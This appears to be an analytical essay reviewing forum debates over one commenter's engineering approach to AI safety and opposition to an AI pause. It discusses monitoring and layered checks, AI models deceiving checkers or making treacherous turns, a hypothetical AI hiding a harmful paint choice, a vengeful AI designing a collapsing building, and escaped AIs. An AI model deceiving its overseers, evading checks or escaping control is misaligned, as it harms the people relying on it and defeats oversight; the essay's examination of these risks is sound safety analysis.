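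Monroe's tools are examples of myopic AI, which optimises only the immediate task and has no long-term goals. Hobson's simpler objection was that myopic AI can still be misaligned. While discussing bridges, he imagined an AI choosing a paint that was highly toxic to the local fish and not telling anyone. It could do this without plotting anything if its objective took no account of fish.

### Stopping, checking and limiting the damage

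Monroe expected some of these systems to fail and proposed further safeguards. One, described on the EA Forum, was a detector that measures how closely the current input resembles the training data. A brake robot that met a car unlike any it had trained on would stop. The detector's strictness would determine how narrow the AI became in practice.

A surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation, so for this case Monroe relied on interlocks, simple physical or electronic devices that block a dangerous action whatever the software commands. Engineers were using them fifty years ago to protect people from radiation. If hospitals also fixed the robot in place and restricted its network links, it could kill only the patient.

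A major advantage of an interlock is that it works even if nobody understands the AI, but it can only block physical actions. Monroe called GPT-4 "perfectly safe" on a local computer as long as its text could only appear on a screen and not run as commands. That claim leaves out the person reading the screen, who might do what the text recommends.

Demski doubted that inputs would stay familiar for long. Bing's chatbot could search the web, where it found reports of its own earlier conversations, so the internet served as a memory that its developers had not given it. It could get upset again with a user who had revealed its code name, Sydney. He added that an AI released in 2023 has to work in 2025, when the world no longer matches its training data.

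Monroe agreed, and answered with a story about three AIs. The first, Sydney, wants revenge and designs a building that will collapse. It has to submit the plans in a standard format, with testable claims about the structure. A second AI, Tim, checks those claims in isolation, using reference data that never changes. A third, Bob, runs the construction machinery and is supposed to catch the problem if Sydney has designed the building to stand once finished but fall down during construction.

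In real teams of AI agents, dividing up the work can make this sort of checking worse. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams act less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting them criticise each other didn't reliably help, but naming one of them safety lead did. Tim has exactly one job and can't assume that somebody else is doing it, so the finding counts less against Monroe's argument. But it means that adding AIs won't make a system safe unless someone assigns the checking.

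Monroe also wanted to use the least compute that would do the job, since they thought extra intelligence brought little benefit. Yudkowsky partly agreed. In *Full Transcript* he said that any alignment technique that worked would involve running the AI within careful limits and not giving it all the available computing power. He worried that somebody would steal the system and remove the limits. Monroe hoped to keep an AI from knowing whether a task was real, but Hobson thought this would be hard to achieve.

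With all these limits, the AI might not be worth having. Nate Soares told Drexler that splitting AI into separate services would either leave out what is central to intelligence or put enough of it into one service to bring back the whole alignment problem. Hobson made a similar complaint, that Monroe's factory jobs didn't need a superintelligence, and added that engineers spend less time taking parts out of a machine than on tasks like repairing it after a part has snapped off inside.

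The best answer came from someone in the Bankless thread, probably Monroe, who argued that designing nanotechnology would take a deep knowledge of physics and an enormous working memory, but no social skill or talent for deception. The AI doing it would therefore not need to be an agent. AlphaFold is a modest example of such a tool. But Monroe never settled how much design work AI could be trusted with. On the EA Forum, Monroe called the design of a medium-sized airliner "completely doable" for restricted models, but the LessWrong comments that are very probably theirs rule out trusting a superintelligence with a new bridge.

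### Learning from failures

Monroe didn't expect any of this to work perfectly at first, and said safety would be "empirical". Engineers would measure how often a system failed, record the failures, add them to its simulator, then retrain the system and test it again before sending it back to work. Self-driving cars were the model for this process. Their developers train the systems on recorded driving, check the simulator against real cars, and then try the finished software on the road without letting it learn as it goes.

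If a robot botches each brake job with probability p, its chance of doing n jobs in a row without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives n × p ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean trials, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

To show that the robot is 99.999 percent reliable, the engineers need p below 0.00001, which takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. At an hour per job, a hundred robots working day and night would finish in about four months. A single failure would raise the total to about 474,000, and if the engineers then changed the software to fix it, they would strictly have to start again. Brakes could be tested this way, though it would be expensive.

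The result applies only to jobs like those in the test. A type of car that turns up once in a million jobs has about a 26 percent chance of appearing in a test of 300,000. The detector for unfamiliar inputs is meant to cover such cases, so engineers would have to test the detector too. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way during and after the test, which would be false for an AI preparing a treacherous turn.

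A footnote in the Translucent Thoughts post illustrates how much learning from failures might help against deliberate deception. In its example, an AI runs for ten years and starts out producing one deceptive plan an hour. If developers learn nothing from these plans, the chance that at least one gets past the checks is 0.08, which implies that the checks miss about one in a million. If developers learn from each plan, so that the gap before the next one grows by 1 percent, the AI produces about 700 deceptive plans over the decade instead of nearly 88,000, and the footnote gives the chance of missing at least one as 0.0006.

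That is a big improvement from very little learning, and probably the best numerical support for Monroe's approach. But it depends on the checks staying as good as they were. If training against the plans that developers catch also makes the remaining ones harder to spot, as happened in OpenAI's experiment, developers will miss a larger share of the plans. They will also detect fewer plans, which would look like success from the outside.

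Yudkowsky accepts that people learn this way. In *Full Transcript* he said that fields such as cryptography historically learned from disasters that their systems were insecure. He objected that nobody can do this with the first critical try. Even a failure rate of one in 100,000, excellent for a brake robot, isn't much comfort if a single failure kills everyone and the system runs millions of times.

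He also doubted that smaller disasters would teach people enough, because he thought governments had learned very little from COVID. If robotic cars killed 100,000 people, he expected regulators to respond with car rules that did nothing about AGI. He predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people. If he was right, there might never be a warning much larger than the robotic car disaster.

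## Why did Monroe want to build faster instead of pausing?

If disaster could come without a large warning, waiting for one is a bad plan. The obvious alternative is a pause, an agreed or enforced halt to training more capable AI models. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause, and about 30,000 people signed it, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Debate series* (West, 2023) announced that the EA Forum would debate the idea in September. Monroe wasn't one of the invited writers but argued at length in the comments.

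The writers meant different things by a pause. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that nobody would defend the six-month version. Some wanted to pause just before AI became dangerous, some until a regulator was in place, and some for as long as possible. They broadly agreed that governments would have to ban training runs above a certain size, track advanced chips and refuse to sell them to countries that didn't take part.

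### Would governments agree to stop?

Whether or not a pause would be good, Monroe doubted that policymakers would agree to one without a measured threat. A government worried about nuclear attack can identify the likely targets in its cities, multiply the damage at each by the chance that the warhead gets through, and add up the results. Nobody could make a similar estimate for AI, and the possibility of a treacherous turn made the task even harder.

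This was a reasonable prediction about politicians in 2023. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the danger, since a hidden danger would produce the same lack of data. Other commenters thought some of the missing evidence could come from evaluations, which test a finished model for dangerous abilities. If a model explained during a test how to build a nuclear weapon, lawmakers might take notice before anyone got hurt. A critic compared this to walking towards an abyss in thick mist and planning to stop at the last moment.

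Monroe also thought each country would gain too much by cheating on a treaty. He imagined one under which the United States never audits its secret national laboratories, China never checks anything, and Israel openly decides that complying is too risky. Another user replied that nuclear inspectors already deal with this problem. The user argued that a government that expels inspectors can expect sanctions or even airstrikes, and frees its rivals to cheat.

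When someone suggested that a taboo might hold countries back, Monroe brought up the flamethrowers and gas shells of the First World War and doubted there was any taboo people wouldn't break to win. Gas is an awkward example because the European powers held large stocks of it in the Second World War but almost never used it in battle against each other.

The longest argument was with David Manheim, who had written the debate's overview of what a pause would involve. Monroe thought the history of nuclear weapons showed that a pause was impossible. Manheim pointed to the treaties that had limited nuclear arsenals and slowed their spread. Monroe answered that the great powers accepted those limits only after they had enough warheads to destroy each other, and that this was very different from agreeing not to build any. Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that Manheim couldn't name a very powerful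 technology, useful in the short term for profit or war, that countries had effectively banned in the last 150 years. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer, but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind.

In a closing post that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Manheim wrote that Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. He still thought it could happen without a series of extremely improbable events, because he expected countries to want to preserve the status quo.

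Another commenter listed technologies that societies had slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food. The commenter also said that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Someone, almost certainly Monroe, asked in reply whether any of these technologies, fully developed, would let one country invade all the others, and argued that a nuclear monopoly would have allowed this and that AGI would too.

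This is a good answer for the leading powers, since nothing on the list shows one of them giving up a chance at dominance, but it is weaker for everyone else. Arms treaties left the United States and the Soviet Union with enormous arsenals, but probably kept many other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could similarly reduce the number of developers without stopping the leaders.

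One commenter wanted to stigmatise reckless AI development by attaching to it the moral disgust that almost every society feels at murder. Monroe replied that murder rates vary widely, and that police in some places take small bribes to ignore killings between gangs. A society that felt less disgust at AI would get richer, spend the profits on more hardware and research, and own a growing share of the world until other societies dropped their scruples to compete. Monroe called this "runaway differential utility".

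Monroe didn't think disgust explained why countries had left human genetic engineering alone. They thought the benefit was too small and slow for the risk, since it would produce slightly cleverer people in 20 or 30 years, while one undetected editing error could leave a child needing care for life. Still, the taboo on murder keeps murder fairly rare, even though some people break it. Whether a similarly imperfect taboo on AI would be enough depends on how far ahead a single defector could get, which depends on how large AI's benefits are.

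### Does AI pay at once?

Monroe estimated that an OpenAI model returned over 100 percent a year, assuming revenue of $1 billion a month. It is fairly clear that Monroe meant $1 billion a year, because The Information, a technology news site, reported in August 2023 that OpenAI was earning more than $80 million a month.

The other figures were generous, though. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in April that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, not $68 million, which by itself brings the return below 100 percent. The Information had also reported that OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022, so it was far from the 10 percent profit margin that Monroe assumed.

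Revenue has grown enormously since then, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made steady profits. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Anthropic did better. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that it took in $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier, and had an operating loss of $567 million, after making an operating profit the quarter before.

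A model can earn back its training cost while the company loses money building a bigger one, so these losses don't refute Monroe's calculation for a single model. They do undermine his contrast between AI and the technologies that societies held back, which he said had large costs and late payoffs. AI companies now have very large costs too, and their investors are still waiting for much of the payoff. But customers are willing to pay for AI, and a government may care more about what it does for the economy or army than about developers' profits. So countries still have a strong incentive to compete, even though AI has not paid its developers as quickly as Monroe thought it would.

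### Should people judge AI like any other technology?

Monroe had a separate argument that building AI was a good bet. With no AGI to test, nobody knows which past technologies it most resembles. Someone who compares it to a self-replicating bioweapon will expect a catastrophe, but Monroe said choosing that comparison requires information that nobody has. Monroe thought the only rational comparison was with technology as a whole, which has done more good than harm.

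It is hard to know which comparison to use. Under another post in the debate, a commenter observed that people don't usually bring a more intelligent form of life to live with them, and don't usually ban new computer programs either. The first precedent puts the burden of proof on people who want to build AI, and the second puts it on people who want to stop them. The record of past technology also can't include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to add it, so a good average result is weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

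Monroe compared the decision to having a bone-marrow transplant. The treatment kills up to 66 percent of patients in some cases, but without it they all die, so the rational choice is to accept it and hope to survive. Monroe granted that humanity might be one of the patients it kills.

The transplant analogy fits an individual better than a species. Everyone alive today will die eventually, so a person who expects AGI to cure ageing might reasonably accept a large risk, but humanity as a whole isn't known to be dying. The analogy also ignores that even a dying patient may be able to wait. Suppose the chance of surviving a transplant is 34 percent now but will be 60 percent in five years, and the patient has a 90 percent chance of living that long. Waiting raises the overall chance of survival to 54 percent. A patient's decision about a transplant also puts nobody else at risk, whereas an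 AI developer takes the gamble for everyone.

Alexander made a similar comparison in Astral Codex Ten and reached a more cautious conclusion. He gave AI about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world, but thought that without AI, civilisation would more likely than not die out or decline steeply within a century. One reader objected that his evidence fell far short of supporting the second figure. Even with those estimates, Alexander was willing to consider a short, carefully timed pause, because it could greatly improve the odds of AI going well while adding little to the other dangers.

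### How did Monroe plan to win the race?

Monroe wanted to build powerful and reliable AI "as fast as feasible" because he thought whoever won the race would own the planet. Under his plan, developers would keep the hardware for the most capable systems in known places, with plans of the power supplies and network links on file. They would disconnect research systems above a certain scale from outside networks. In an exchange with Manheim, Monroe also proposed restricting retail sales of AI chips and fast connections between them, and finding hidden data centres by their heat or power use.

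Monroe expected some models to escape anyway. He imagined most of them selling services on a grey market while people hunted down the ones that caused trouble. His restricted AIs would build weapons for the hunt, and these would run simple software that couldn't understand language, so an escaped AI couldn't talk them out of attacking.

Monroe's case for building faster assumes that the advantage from greater intelligence levels off, and that an escaped AI would fight a war decided by industrial capacity. An engineered disease, for example, could do terrible harm without the AI matching its opponents' factories. The plan also needs trusted systems to be ready before dangerous ones, which is harder when everyone is hurrying.

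Monroe proposed hardware controls to keep AI from escaping, but they would work just as well for stopping a training run. A government that knows where the big clusters are and controls who can buy the chips has most of what it needs to enforce a pause or another limit on training.

The case for building faster conflicts more deeply with the Hobson thread. Its author, very probably Monroe, wanted to stay for a long time in the orange zone of useful, manageable AI. If the technology allows something stronger, staying there requires every developer to hold back, which is a pause at a higher level of ability. Hobson doubted that civilisation could manage this, which is essentially Monroe's own objection to a pause. Monroe could avoid the conflict if shortages of chips and robots held everyone back without an agreement, but then winning the race quickly would bring less advantage.

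### How did Nora Belrose's case differ?

Nora Belrose, a researcher at the AI group EleutherAI, wrote the debate's best-known case against a pause. She agreed with Monroe that countries would refuse to sign, or would sign and continue in secret. But her main worry was that a partial pause would make AI more dangerous, because research would move to less careful countries and safety researchers would have to test their ideas on old models. Some of the alignment researchers Alexander spoke to thought this last problem wasn't urgent, because they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4.

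Belrose also feared a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. The computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years, so after ten years developers could train models with 16 times as much computing power for the same money. If a government lifted the ban all at once, AI might improve too quickly for anyone to correct its mistakes.

Monroe can't easily use this argument, because in the growth model from the Hobson thread, going from 10,000 chips to 160,000 raises an AI's intelligence by only about 30 percent. If extra compute matters that little, the jump Belrose feared would be modest.

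Belrose thought even a pause that worked would be bad, because enforcing it worldwide could lead to permanent tyranny. She put the chance of that at 30 to 40 percent, and the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1 to 2 percent. Astral Codex Ten dismissed this worry, arguing that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. Manheim complained that Belrose was attacking a temporary pause, which he didn't support. He wanted a lasting system of safety reviews, like the checks on a new building, under which developers could release any model that passed.

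### Have governments moved towards an agreement?

In reply to Monroe's doubts about a treaty, Alexander said governments could start negotiating and sign only if enough others did. Governments have at least begun to talk. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that he gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

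ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses a narrower agreement between the two countries not to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons at each other. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports a call for an international treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear operations. Such agreements fit easily with Monroe's argument about incentives, because a country gains little from giving a machine control of its missiles and so gives up little by promising not to. Neither agreement stops anyone from training a more capable model.

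Proposals in Congress go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major ones, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let it limit how fast AI's abilities grow. None is law, and legislators wrote them without the kind of damage estimate that Monroe thought policymakers would need. If the United States alone adopted such a limit, Monroe's worry about rivals catching up would become more pressing.

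In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the pause supporter Liron Shapira welcomed a government ban on an Anthropic model in June 2026 as proof that people can pause AI, though he thought the reason for the ban was foolish. Anthropic released a newer Fable model that November. So the episode is some evidence that a government can block a product, but it is very little evidence that a government can hold back a whole field.

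### How did readers respond?

Opposing a pause doesn't fully explain Monroe's −69 karma on the EA Forum. Belrose's post also opposed one, and a user who had downvoted it complained that it was the second-highest scoring post in the series at the time. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists Holly Elmore's case for campaigning publicly for a pause at 263 points.

Monroe's tone probably hurt his reception. In one reply to Manheim, which had a score of −25, he opened by asking whether Manheim had any experience with engineering, safety-critical systems or AI. He then made a serious argument that engineers can keep adding checks until a system is good enough. If a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of its outputs and a second check misses 20 percent of those, only 2 percent get through. This works if the second check really does catch the other 80 percent, which is doubtful when a model is checking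 itself. Manheim answered that such guarantees need a complete account of how the system can fail. He also said he didn't want to continue, because the comment seemed designed to mock him.

Some of the hostility was unfair. Under West's announcement, a user called Monroe's opening comment "quite abrasive and arrogant" and suggested looking up the answers or asking ChatGPT. Someone else pointed out that this reply was rather abrasive too. The first user then admitted being tired and distracted and misreading most of the comment, but still disliked its final paragraph, where Monroe proposed using the least compute that would do the job.

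Some of Monroe's LessWrong comments were better received. The February 2023 answer about AI's impact had 22 points, and Demski mostly accepted an argument about stateless systems that was very probably Monroe's.
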